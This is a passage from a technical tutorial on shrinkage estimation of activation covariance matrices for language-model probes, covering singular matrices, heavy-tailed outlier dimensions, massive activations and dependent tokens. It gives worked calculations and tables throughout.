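The formula above applies when n is larger than d. Ledoit and Wolf give a separate version for singular matrices. Since the correction depends only on the size of an eigenvalue, all 3,897 zeros must get the same new value. The ideal value is the average true variance over those dimensions, which was 0.01t in the earlier example with a participation ratio of 20. Linear shrinkage gave 0.10t. Nonlinear shrinkage can therefore remove the tenfold error in the average, but identifying which of these dimensions vary more than others requires a target that contains outside information.

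Code has to handle these zeros explicitly. The width of the smoothing is proportional to the eigenvalue, so an exact zero leads to division by zero. Rounding often turns the zeros into tiny positive numbers, which the formula then handles as real variances. The resulting values are also tiny, and inverting them gives enormous weights. A program should compute the rank of S first and set the eigenvalues beyond that rank separately.

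One way to set the eigenvalues is to split the sample, an approach that Ledoit and Wolf describe for nonlinear shrinkage in general. We compute the eigenvectors from one part of the sample, measure the variance of the rest along each eigenvector, and average these variances over many splits. To replace the zero eigenvalues, we can take the component of each held-out activation outside the span of the first part, and divide the average squared length of these components by the number of dimensions outside that span.

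When d exceeds n − 1, Holstege and colleagues instead compute the corrections from the n × n matrix of inner products and apply them only to the non-zero eigenvalues. The other eigenvalues stay at zero, so the whitening discards those dimensions, as a pseudo-inverse would. Two programs that both offer "nonlinear shrinkage" can therefore treat most of the space in opposite ways.

Combining methods can also make the estimate worse when S is singular. *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (Thornton, 2026) uses targets that average S over a group of symmetries. One variant first corrects S with nonlinear shrinkage, then mixes the result with the target. On small image patches with few samples, this made the estimate substantially worse. The corrected matrix was worse than the target alone, so cross-validation chose only the target (ρ = 1), and the estimate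 lost the useful contribution of the uncorrected S. Thornton recommends mixing the target with S itself, or using ordinary Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage when samples are less scarce.

### The best shrinkage depends on its purpose

Donoho and colleagues derived the best eigenvalue corrections for the spiked model under 26 measures of error, and found that the corrections differ greatly between measures. The example with one direction of variance 100 shows why. The sample eigenvector v has a squared cosine of 0.83 with the true direction, so 17% of its squared length lies in directions with variance 1. Suppose we know that the background variance is 1 and only have to choose the variance for v.

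Setting the variance along v to its true value, 0.827 × 100 + 0.173 × 1 = 82.9, minimises the squared error of Σ. Minimising the squared error of the precision matrix requires matching the true precision along v, 0.827/100 + 0.173/1 = 0.181, which corresponds to a variance of only 5.5. The 17% of v that lies in ordinary directions hardly affects the variance but accounts for nearly all of the precision. Stein's loss, a common measure of error for covariance matrices, also gives 5.5. Minimising the largest error in any direction gives 100.

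A probe is judged by yet another criterion, the true within-class variance along the LDA direction. LDA chooses the direction with the smallest estimated within-class variance among those with a given gap between the class means. Ledoit and Wolf (2020) use a measure of this kind, for a δ with no particular relation to Σ. They prove that the best correction for this measure is the same, up to an overall scale, as the best correction for the squared error of Σ. For such a δ, the right value is therefore 82.9, even though the probe uses the inverse.

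But a real concept may lie partly along a high-variance direction. Suppose we know δ exactly, and it has components of 3 along the true leading direction and 3 along an ordinary one. The accuracies for Gaussian activations are as follows.

| Variance assigned to v | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| 1 (the probe uses δ alone) | 62% |
| 5.5 (best for the precision matrix) | 72% |
| 82.9 (best for Σ) | 80% |
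| infinite (the probe ignores v) | 81% |
| Σ known exactly | 93% |

Ignoring v is slightly better than using its correct variance, but the probe still picks up some of the noisy leading direction because v is not quite aligned with it. No choice of eigenvalue gets close to 93%, because the remaining loss comes from the error in the eigenvector.

One can also shrink the precision matrix directly, but this is harder because the usual squared-error measures give no explicit formula for it, as *A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012) notes. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) combines the inverse of S with a target and uses the pseudo-inverse when d exceeds n. This needs care with few prompts because, if the target is the identity and both weights are positive, the directions that the sample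 does not cover get the lowest precision, whereas inverting a shrunk covariance gives them the highest.

### Setting the intensity on the task itself

Bartz and colleagues call squared error only a proxy for classification accuracy, so with enough labels it is better to choose ρ by cross-validating the probe. The search takes little compute because one eigendecomposition of the n × n matrix works for every ρ. Candidate values should be spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. Related prompts must stay in the same fold, and the final accuracy should be measured on examples not used to choose ρ.

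With 200 labelled prompts and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. Comparing intensities on the same prompts and using a smoother score, such as the log loss, both reduce the noise, but neighbouring values will often still be indistinguishable. The formula's ρ can then be used to choose between them. Cross-validation also requires much more computation with several targets, because ten candidate values for each of three intensities give up to 1,000 combinations. This is why Bartz and colleagues use a quadratic program instead.

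Without labels, one can choose ρ by how well a Gaussian with the shrunk covariance predicts held-out activations, as Thornton does. Apart from constants, a direction with true variance v and estimated variance s adds log s + v/s to the expected score, where lower is better. This term is smallest at s = v, and the penalty for a wrong s depends on the ratio of the two variances rather than their difference, so low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. In the example where 3,897 dimensions have a true variance of 0.01t, this score is best at an intensity near 0.01, while the squared-error formula gives 0.10. The score suits anomaly detection, which depends on the whole precision matrix. For a probe, accuracy on labelled examples is still the better guide, because a good fit in thousands of directions unrelated to the concept does not improve classification.

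## Heavy tails and outlier dimensions

Every formula for ρ has a denominator that grows with the squared eigenvalues of S, so one coordinate with very large activations can determine the shrinkage of all the other directions. Language models often have such coordinates, and the right way to treat them depends on how their values are distributed.

Suppose most coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 1. Centring removes this offset. Another coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. Centring does nothing to it, and it has 900 times the variance of the others, but 200 activations are still enough to estimate that variance to within about 10%. A third coordinate is 100 on 1% of texts and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is only about 10, but its distribution has a heavy tail, and a sample of 200 texts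 could easily contain none of the large values or five of them.

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 95 for the coordinate with rare large values, and shifting or rescaling a coordinate does not change it. *Linear shrinkage of sample covariance matrix or matrices under elliptical distributions* (Ollila, 2023) gives the squared standard error of a sample variance, divided by the squared true variance, as 2/(n − 1) + k/n, where k is the excess kurtosis. With 200 activations, the standard error is therefore 10% of the true variance for a normal coordinate and 70% for the one with k = 95.

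### What researchers have measured

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded activations at individual words in 25 models. The largest absolute value was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the same layers of the Qwen2.5 models, a very small number of principal components explained 95% of the variance, so the large values there seem to vary between words and not just reflect a constant offset, which centring would remove. The variance was similarly concentrated in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, but not in those of Llama, Gemma or OLMo-2.

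At the final layer, the concentration is milder. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured it in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 2,048 tokens from 100 prompts. On average, the coordinate with the highest variance accounted for about 9% of the total (1% to 17% across models), and the top five for about 19%. In the middle layers of all eight models, including two Llama models, one direction had essentially all the variance. This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's result for Llama, but the two groups used different tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all the tokens of each prompt, presumably including the first, whose activations can differ enormously from the rest.

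They also clipped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations and recomputed the participation ratio, which hardly changed. This clipping lowers the variance of a normal coordinate by only 0.5%, but it would remove about 90% of the variance of the coordinate that is 100 on 1% of texts. So the top coordinates at the final layer seem to have high variance without very heavy tails.

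Some final-layer coordinates are large on most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ranked all absolute activations from 50,000 Wikipedia passages and identified coordinates whose median was in the top 1%. They found 4 to 38 in each of eight models, which have 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. A good part of these large values may therefore be an offset. Setting the 38 coordinates in Qwen-14B to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, while removing 38 random coordinates had almost no effect. In most of the models, the outlier coordinates make common words such as "the" more likely. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so each layer needs its own check.

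Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured offsets in language, vision, protein and genomic models by dividing the length of the mean activation by the combined standard deviation of all coordinates. The ratio was below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. Centring removes even large offsets, but it leaves unequal variances unchanged. In one layer of Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components still accounted for 99% of the variance after centring.

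Simon and colleagues also measured the kurtosis of each coordinate separately. It averaged less than about 0.3 in most of the layers they examined, but reached 1.4 in the middle of the protein model ESM3. These figures are hard to compare with the excess kurtosis of 81 that Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reports for a language model with 160 million parameters, because Vemula pooled the values of all coordinates. Pooling coordinates with different variances can produce a high kurtosis even if every coordinate is normal. For example, pooling 999 normal coordinates of variance 1 with one of variance 1,000 gives an excess kurtosis of about 750.

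### The first token

Researchers call the most extreme values massive activations. Vemula, summarising earlier work, describes them as a few coordinates that reach thousands of times the median magnitude, usually at the first token of a text or at a delimiter such as a full stop. They appear within the first few layers and then stay nearly constant. Setting just the largest few to zero makes the model's performance collapse.

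The tokens we keep determine whether massive activations enter the covariance. If we pool all tokens of 100-token texts, one vector in 100 comes from a first token, as in the example with a kurtosis of 95. Keeping only the last token excludes the first tokens. But the last token may be a full stop in some prompts and a word in others, and a massive activation at the full stops would then become the main source of variance. Ending every prompt with the same token avoids this.

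Averaging over the whole prompt can make the direction of greatest variance reflect prompt length. If the first token has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens have values near 0, the average is about 400 for a 20-token prompt and 200 for a 40-token prompt. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this.

Dropping first tokens does not remove every outlier. In Vemula's standard model with 290 million parameters, the most prominent coordinate was about as large at the first token as at the others, so it would remain. The same coordinate was the most prominent in 92% of layers.

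### Invertible, optimal and estimable

Heavy tails do not affect the most basic benefit of shrinkage. For any non-zero vector u,

uᵀ[(1 − ρ)S + ρT]u ≥ ρ uᵀTu.

If ρ is positive and T is positive definite, the right side is positive, so the shrunk matrix has an inverse. This holds for any data at all, even copies of a single prompt. (The diagonal target is positive definite only if every coordinate varies in the sample.)

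The best intensity, b²/(a² + b²), requires finite fourth moments, because the expected squared error b² involves products of four coordinates. In Ollila and Raninen (2018), *Optimal shrinkage covariance matrix estimation under random sampling from elliptical distributions*, the only other condition is that the vectors are independent and identically distributed. If the fourth moments are infinite, every intensity below 1 has an infinite expected error, so minimizing the expected error means ignoring the sample. That would be a mistake, because S still converges to a finite Σ as n grows with d fixed.

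Estimating the best shrinkage intensity accurately requires stronger assumptions. Ledoit and Wolf estimate b² from the average of ℓₖ⁴, where ℓₖ is the length of the k-th centred vector. The accuracy of that average depends on its variance, which involves eighth powers of the lengths, so their theory requires finite eighth moments.

| Formula | Distribution | Moments | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
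| Ledoit–Wolf | any | bounded eighth, on average | products of different coordinates nearly uncorrelated on average |
| Ollila and Raninen | elliptical | fourth | variance spread over many directions |
| Rao–Blackwell and OAS | Gaussian | all exist | mean zero, or a correction for estimating it |
| Bodnar | mixture of independent components | slightly more than fourth | largest eigenvalue grows no faster than √d |

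All of them also assume that the vectors are independent, which neighbouring tokens are not.

The hardest condition to meet is that variance be spread over many directions. Ollila states this condition in terms of sphericity, which is d divided by the participation ratio R of Σ. Sphericity must become negligible compared with d as d grows, so R must grow without limit. A layer where R is 1.02 is about as far from this as possible, because R cannot be less than 1.

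### How heavy tails change the error of S

Elliptical distributions are a convenient model of heavy tails. One way to produce one is to draw a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ and multiply all its coordinates by the same random number g, where g² has mean 1. Most vectors then have ordinary lengths and a few are very long. Every coordinate has the same excess kurtosis k, and Ollila and Raninen use κ = k/3, which in this construction is the variance of g². They prove that the expected squared error of S is

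b² = (1/(n − 1) + κ/n)(tr Σ)² + (1/(n − 1) + 2κ/n) tr(Σ²).

The kurtosis affects the error because multiplying a vector by g multiplies its outer product by g² and the squared entries of that product by g⁴, which averages 1 + κ. When κ = 0, the error is the same as in the Gaussian case.

The multivariate t distribution has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom, ν, are lower. For ν > 4, κ = 2/(ν − 4), so ν = 5 gives κ = 2. With 200 vectors, this raises the factor in front of (tr Σ)² from 0.0050 to 0.0150, roughly tripling the leading term.

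In the two-dimensional example, where Σ has eigenvalues 9 and 1, ten Gaussian vectors with a known mean gave an expected error of 18.2 and a best shrinkage intensity of 0.36. If the vectors instead come from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same covariance, the expected error rises to 71 and the best intensity to 0.69.

When many directions carry the variance, the second term is small and the best intensity is approximately

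ρ = 1/(1 + (n/(1 + κ))(1/R − 1/d)).

This is the earlier formula with n replaced by n/(1 + κ). When κ = 2, for example, 200 activations are about as informative as 67 Gaussian ones, so the estimate needs correspondingly heavier shrinkage.

### Which formulas respond

Bodnar and colleagues' estimator assumes independent components, although they call it distribution-free. The shared factor g breaks this assumption because a large value in one coordinate makes large values in the others more likely. Their formula still estimates b² by (tr S)²/n, which is too small by a factor of about 1 + κ, while the denominator, which includes tr(S²), grows with the heavy tails. The resulting intensity is therefore the best one divided by 1 + κ.

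The formula therefore moves in the wrong direction. The table uses d = 4,096, n = 200 and R = 200, and replaces each sample quantity with its expected value.

| Distribution | κ | Best ρ | Ledoit–Wolf | Rao–Blackwell | OAS | Bodnar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

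Heavier tails require more shrinkage, but the three formulas that use only S and n shrink less as the tails get heavier. The Ledoit–Wolf formula correctly shrinks more, because its fourth-moment term, the average of ℓₖ⁴, measures how much the lengths ℓₖ vary.

Its estimate can still be far off in any one sample. With 5 degrees of freedom, vectors longer than three times the root-mean-square length account for about 44% of the expected value of ℓₖ⁴. About half of all samples of 200 contain no such vector, and in those samples the formula usually underestimates b². The eighth moments are infinite for this distribution, so the formula's theoretical guarantees don't apply.

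If one vector out of 200 is so long that it contributes nearly all of S, the Ledoit–Wolf intensity is about 0.995 and Bodnar's is 0.005. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage then nearly discards the sample, while Bodnar's formula lets that one vector dominate the estimate. Finding out why the vector is so long would be better than using either estimate. A quick check for such cases is the variance of ℓₖ² divided by the square of its mean. For an elliptical distribution with variance spread over many directions, this ratio is close to κ.

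Activations appear to violate the independent-components assumption. If thousands of independent components contributed about equally, their sum along a random direction would be close to normal, however heavy each component's tails. Simon and colleagues projected 100,000 activations from one ESM3 layer onto each of 5,000 random directions. The largest projection was typically 8.0 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.3 for normal data. So either a few directions dominate or the lengths of the centred vectors vary a lot, and both would undermine Bodnar's formula. ESM3 is a protein model, but the lengths of activation vectors seem to vary across tokens in language models too. Dividing each token's activation by its scale raised the offset ratio by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2.

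Ollila and Raninen avoid eighth moments by estimating κ and R separately. For κ, they average the kurtosis of all coordinates and divide by 3. For R, one of their two methods centres the vectors and scales each to length 1, so that long vectors count no more than short ones. It centres with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, because a few extreme vectors can shift the ordinary mean. In the notation used here, the estimate of R is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine between pairs of vectors, and all the cosines come from the n × n matrix K. Ollila (2017) says in *Optimal High-Dimensional Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Elliptical Distributions* that the approach is consistent for every elliptical distribution with finite fourth moments. In Ollila and Raninen's simulations, it often had a significantly lower error than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage,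 particularly with small samples.

Averaging over coordinates makes the estimate of κ unreliable for activations. An elliptical distribution gives every coordinate the same kurtosis, whereas massive activations affect only a few coordinates. If one coordinate out of 4,096 has an excess kurtosis of 95 and the others are normally distributed, the estimate of κ is 0.008, even if that coordinate accounts for most of the variance. Checking the kurtosis of each coordinate separately would reveal the outlier.

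### One dominant direction

A dominant direction can distort the shrinkage intensity even when the data are Gaussian. With d = 4,096, n = 200 and a sample participation ratio of 100, the participation-ratio formula gives ρ = 0.51. The shrunk matrix therefore has a variance of 0.51 times the average in any direction where the sample shows no variation.

If we now add one direction with 90% of the total variance and leave the rest unchanged, the squared variance shares sum to 0.9² + 0.1²/100 = 0.8101, so the participation ratio drops to 1.23 and ρ to 0.006. The average variance t is now ten times the average over the other directions, because it includes the dominant one. The shrunk matrix gives the uncovered directions a variance of ρt, which is 6% of the average over the non-dominant directions, down from about half.

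The same calculation for other shares gives a surprising pattern.

| Share of the dominant direction | Participation ratio of S | ρ | Variance in uncovered directions, relative to the non-dominant average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 9% | 61 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 17% | 28 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 1.23 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | 1.002 | 0.005 | 5.0 |

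The last column falls and then rises, because ρ cannot drop much below 1/n while t keeps growing relative to the other directions. At 99%, roughly the share Quemy measured in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the result happens to match the first row. At 99.9%, the uncovered directions get five times the average variance. These directions are the same in every row, so the estimate for them depends almost entirely on an unrelated direction.

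The choice of formula matters less here. At a share of 90%, Ledoit–Wolf, Rao–Blackwell and OAS all give a shrinkage intensity of about 0.011 for Gaussian data, which sets the variance in the uncovered directions to 11% of the average. Each is correct by its own criterion, squared error, which depends mostly on the high-variance directions.

Without the dominant direction, the inverse of the matrix weights an uncovered direction about 20 times as heavily as a typical covered one. With a dominant direction at 90%, the factor is about 330. The probe then relies mostly on directions about which the sample contains no information, which is close to the reverse of the pseudo-inverse's failure.

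A simple fix is to treat the dominant direction separately. We keep its sample variance, remove it from S, and compute ρ and t from what remains. The intensity for the other directions is then 0.51 again. Because the dominant direction has 90% of the variance, the sample eigenvector has a cosine above 0.999 with the true direction, so 200 prompts are enough to identify it. Bartz and colleagues similarly rescale the leading components while computing the intensities, but their target still uses the average over all directions unless we change that too.

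The shares of 1% to 17% that Chakraborty and colleagues found at the final layer would do less damage. In the table, a coordinate with 9% of the variance lowers ρ from 0.51 to 0.31. The middle layers, where researchers often place probes, are the ones to check first.

### What each remedy estimates

Most remedies for outliers change which matrix we estimate, so a lower error is useful only if the new matrix still suits the purpose.

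| Remedy | What it estimates | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Drop first tokens | covariance at the other positions | outliers at other tokens |
| Clip extreme values | covariance of the clipped activations | high variance without heavy tails |
| Standardise coordinates | correlation matrix | heavy tails, and dominant directions spread over many coordinates |
| Regularised Tyler | Σ up to scale, shrunk toward the identity, if the data are elliptical | extreme values in single coordinates |
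| Robust nonlinear shrinkage | Σ up to scale, if the data are elliptical | extreme values in single coordinates |

Dropping first tokens is the easiest to justify, because few probes or detectors will be used on them. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so if all prompts start with the same token, its activation is the same in each one and carries no information about the prompt.

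Clipping limits the influence of rare values, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Outliers inflate the standard deviation of the unclipped data, so a threshold based on the median absolute deviation is safer. Clipping also distorts any concept that appears mainly through large activations. If a detector uses the covariance of clipped activations but scores unclipped ones, ordinary extreme values will look like anomalies.

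Standardising stops a high-variance coordinate from determining ρ, but it doesn't change the kurtosis. If the kurtosis is 95, the estimated standard deviation is unreliable too. Standardising, like using the diagonal target, also helps little when a dominant direction is spread evenly over many coordinates.

Tyler's estimator deals with vectors whose overall scale varies. It starts from a guess for Σ, weights each vector's outer product by the inverse of its squared Mahalanobis distance, recomputes the matrix and repeats. Doubling a vector's length multiplies its outer product by four and its weight by a quarter, so lengths have no effect. The original method needs more vectors than dimensions. A regularised version solves

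Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)(d/n) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ/(xₖᵀΣ̂⁻¹xₖ) + ρI,

where Σₖ is a sum over the n centred vectors. This version has a serious limitation when prompts are few. Multiplying both sides by Σ̂⁻¹ and taking the trace gives tr(Σ̂⁻¹) = d. But the matrix has eigenvalue ρ in at least d − n directions, which already contribute (d − n)/ρ to that trace. So ρ must exceed 1 − n/d, which is 0.951 for 200 prompts and d = 4,096. Another version rescales the matrix to a fixed trace after every step and works at any positive intensity.

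The spatial sign covariance takes less computation. It is the ordinary covariance of the centred vectors after each is divided by its length. For elliptical data it has the right eigenvectors but not the right eigenvalues. Ollila notes that it tolerates contamination in up to half of the vectors when centred at the spatial median, compared with a fraction of 1/d for Tyler's original estimator. When the 200 vectors are nearly perpendicular, the regularised Tyler iteration also gives them all about equal influence, so it has little advantage over the spatial sign covariance.

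Scaling vectors by length can make their contributions more uneven if one direction dominates. With 90% of the variance in one direction, a vector's length depends mostly on its value there. Vectors with a small value in that direction are short, so dividing by length inflates all their other coordinates. For Gaussian data, the contributions to the other directions become as uneven as in an elliptical distribution with κ of about 0.9. Removing the dominant direction before scaling is therefore better.

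In *R-NL* (2022), Hediger, Näf and Wolf combine Tyler's approach with nonlinear shrinkage. The combined method suits elliptical data with very unequal eigenvalues, but it still cannot distinguish among the 3,897 dimensions the data do not cover.

Both robust methods give less weight to whole vectors. This is appropriate when all coordinates of an activation are unusually large together, but when only one coordinate is extreme, it needlessly reduces the weight of the other 4,095 normal ones. Both methods also leave the overall scale of Σ undetermined, so a detector's threshold on Mahalanobis distance needs to be recalibrated on ordinary activations.

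## Dependent tokens, templates and hand-picked prompts

The intensity formulas assume independent draws, but tokens from one prompt are dependent, which makes S noisier than the formulas assume. We can correct ρ for that. Prompts that a researcher writes by hand are also not a random sample of the population we care about, so S estimates the wrong covariance matrix. We cannot detect this second problem from any intensity computed from the same prompts.

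### What fifty tokens of one prompt are worth

Suppose we keep k tokens from each of N prompts, so n = Nk. The prompts are independent, and the activations are Gaussian with a known mean of zero. Let x and y be the activations at two tokens of the same prompt, with correlation r in every direction, so the covariance between xᵢ and yⱼ is rΣᵢⱼ.

Each entry Sᵢⱼ is an average of n products xᵢxⱼ, and its variance depends on how strongly those products vary together. For Gaussian variables,

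Cov(xᵢxⱼ, yᵢyⱼ) = E[xᵢyᵢ]E[xⱼyⱼ] + E[xᵢyⱼ]E[xⱼyᵢ] = r²(ΣᵢᵢΣⱼⱼ + Σᵢⱼ²).

Setting r = 1 gives the variance of a single product. Every product shares its prompt with k − 1 others, so

Var(Sᵢⱼ) = (1 + (k − 1)r²) · (ΣᵢᵢΣⱼⱼ + Σᵢⱼ²)/n.

Without the first factor, this is the variance for independent vectors, so the n tokens are equivalent to n/(1 + (k − 1)r²) independent ones. With 100 prompts of 50 tokens and r = 0.5, the factor is 13.25, and the 5,000 tokens are equivalent to about 377 independent vectors. Longer prompts hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed N/r², which is 400 here. Dependence affects a mean more than a covariance, since it increases the variance of the mean by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. For estimating the mean, the same 5,000 tokens are equivalent to only 196 independent vectors.

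The next table gives the shrinkage intensity for d = 4,096 and a population participation ratio of 200. The values in the last column come from putting expected values into the Ledoit–Wolf formula and treating the tokens as independent.

| Correlation r | Equivalent independent vectors | Best ρ | Ledoit–Wolf ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 3,356 | 0.06 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 924 | 0.19 | 0.034 |
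| 0.5 | 377 | 0.36 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.51 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 123 | 0.63 | 0.015 |

The formula's intensity falls as the best intensity rises. The extra noise makes the eigenvalues of S more unequal, which raises the formula's denominator, but it hardly changes the numerator, the estimated error of S.

### How strongly the tokens of a text are correlated

The derivation assumes that r is the same for every pair of tokens in a prompt. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between centred activations a given number of tokens apart, scaled so that identical activations give 1. If r differs between directions, this measure is its variance-weighted average. Across five models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B, the correlation decays within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest layers it levels off at a plateau that spans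 the whole context. Shuffling the tokens of each text removed the decay but left the plateau, which therefore comes from an offset that all tokens of a text share. A constant r thus describes distant tokens in deep layers fairly well but understates the correlation between neighbours.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations of the preceding 500 tokens, and found that this can account for up to 80% of its variance. This percentage cannot be used as r, because 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would capture 12% of a random vector's variance, and unrelated texts also share high-variance directions. They also found that the correlations depend on position in the text, so pooling all tokens averages over positions with different statistics.

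The assumption that r is equal in all directions is the least realistic. Activations hardly change from token to token along a direction that encodes a prompt's topic or language, but they change constantly along one that encodes the current word. In the table's terms, the same 5,000 tokens could be equivalent to 123 independent vectors along the first direction and 3,356 along the second. A probe for a property of the whole prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, relies on directions of the first kind, so the number of prompts is a better guide to its sample size than the number of tokens.

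Using r² also assumes Gaussian data. *Shrinkage for Covariance Estimation* (2018) gives the general rule for a single variable, in which the variance of the sample variance depends on the correlations between the squared values. With heavy tails, these correlations can be larger or smaller than r².

### Correcting the intensity for dependence

Statisticians met this problem in time series, where each observation resembles the previous ones. Sancetta (2008) extended shrinkage to such data in *Sample Covariance Shrinkage for High Dimensional Dependent Data*. *Covariance shrinkage for autocorrelated data* (Bartz and Müller, 2014) describes the method, which adds to the usual variance estimate the covariances between values of the product xᵢxⱼ up to b time steps apart.

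Sancetta's estimate is consistent as n grows, but Bartz and Müller show that it is too low in finite samples. To compute each covariance, the method subtracts Sᵢⱼ from the products. Since Sᵢⱼ comes from the same data, it follows the data's chance fluctuations, and subtracting it removes some of the variation the method is supposed to measure. This happens at every time lag, so a larger b makes the bias worse. Bartz and Müller correct for it by dividing by a number smaller than n, about 102 when n = 250 and b = 90.

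They simulated 200 Gaussian variables with 250 observations each. As in the table above, the standard formula's shrinkage intensity fell while the best intensity rose. The corrected estimate had no visible bias and worked for any b long enough to cover the correlation. They also tried it on the recordings of imagined movements described earlier. With ten training trials, it classified more accurately than standard shrinkage for about 78% of the people. Cross-validation did about as well with ten trials and better with more, so the correction is most useful when labels are scarce.

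A method based on time lags fits one long text better than many short prompts. If the correlation levels off at a plateau, b has to cover the whole prompt anyway. It is simpler to treat each prompt as a single observation. Let Sₚ be the average outer product of the centred tokens in prompt p. If all prompts have the same length, S is the average of these N matrices, which are independent of each other however the tokens within a prompt are related. The Ledoit–Wolf argument then applies to prompts instead of tokens, and the estimated squared error of S becomes

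b² ≈ Σₚ ‖Sₚ − S‖²/N².

No value of r is needed. (With few prompts, N(N − 1) is a better divisor than N².)

The four centred vectors of the earlier example, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), gave b² = 20.5 when treated as independent. If the first two come from one prompt and the last two from another, each ‖Sₚ − S‖² is 82 and b² is 164/4 = 41, twice as large. The two tokens in each prompt are exact opposites (r = −1), so their outer products are identical and the second token adds no information about the covariance. With k = 2 tokens per prompt, the factor 1 + (k − 1)r² is also 2.

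In formulas that need only S and n, we can replace n with the effective number of vectors. In the case with r = 0.5, this number is 377, and Bodnar's formula then gives the correct intensity of 0.36.

Nonlinear shrinkage needs a correction for correlated samples too. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) simulated data with true eigenvalues of 1 and 3 and a correlation that decays over about three time steps. A formula that models the decay had an error ratio of 12% (lower is better), compared with 53% for a formula that assumes independent samples. Fitting the eigenvalues by cross-validation also gave 12% without modeling the decay.

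Shrinkage is still worth using when tokens are dependent. In the simulated time series of *Projection inference for high-dimensional covariance matrices with structured shrinkage targets* (2022), shrinkage with weights computed from the data always had a smaller error than S. An intensity that is too low usually still helps, but much less than a better-chosen one would.

### Templates, contrast pairs and model-written prompts

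Researchers often build prompts from a template, a fixed text with a slot for the part that changes. Prompts that share a template have correlated activations, and the same formula applies with the template as the group. Suppose that r is 0.5 between two prompts with the same template and 0 otherwise. Two hundred prompts split evenly between two templates are equivalent to about 8 independent prompts. With 20 templates of ten prompts each, they are equivalent to about 62. If every prompt has a different template, all 200 count as independent.

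When all prompts share one template, the problem is selection rather than dependence. The template's constant contribution to the activations is part of the sample mean, so centring removes it. S is then a good estimate of the covariance within that template, but it doesn't include variation between templates, and adding more prompts of the same form doesn't fix this.

Using a few templates has the opposite side effect. The differences between the template means add directions to S, up to three for four templates. If these directions have high variance, they lower the participation ratio, which lowers the shrinkage intensity for every other direction, just as the dominant directions in the previous section do.

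A steering vector can be estimated precisely from few prompts and still depend heavily on the prompt template. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same 36 behaviours, such as adding an instruction, adding examples, or appending the answer. With an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs of prompts were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. But vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86. Part of the gap arises because the activation is recorded at the answer for some types and just before it for others. Even among the types without an appended answer, the similarities were only 0.32 to 0.44. A covariance matrix estimated from one prompt type should therefore be treated at least as cautiously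 as a steering vector estimated that way.

Contrast pairs are two prompts that differ only in the concept, for example a true statement and its negation. They work very well for estimating δ because subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shared content. If the two activations of a pair have a correlation of 0.95, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated mean difference by a factor of 20. But the same correlation makes the covariance estimate less precise. With k = 2, it multiplies the variance of S by 1 + 0.95², or about 1.9, so the 200 prompts in 100 pairs estimate Σ only about as precisely as 105 independent prompts would. This is another reason to estimate δ and Σ from different text.

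Prompts written by a language model can have both faults. If the model repeats a few sentence patterns, each pattern acts as an unrecorded template. The prompts may also lack the typos, odd formatting and changes of subject that real users produce, in which case they have too little variance along the corresponding directions.

### A direction that the prompts never varied

Missing variance matters most when we invert the covariance matrix. Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, one for a concept and one for prompt length. In the text on which we will use the probe, the variance is 1 along the concept direction and 4 along the length direction. The class means differ by 2 along the concept direction and by only 0.2 along the length direction. The hand-picked prompts are nearly all the same length, so their variance along the length direction is 0.01.

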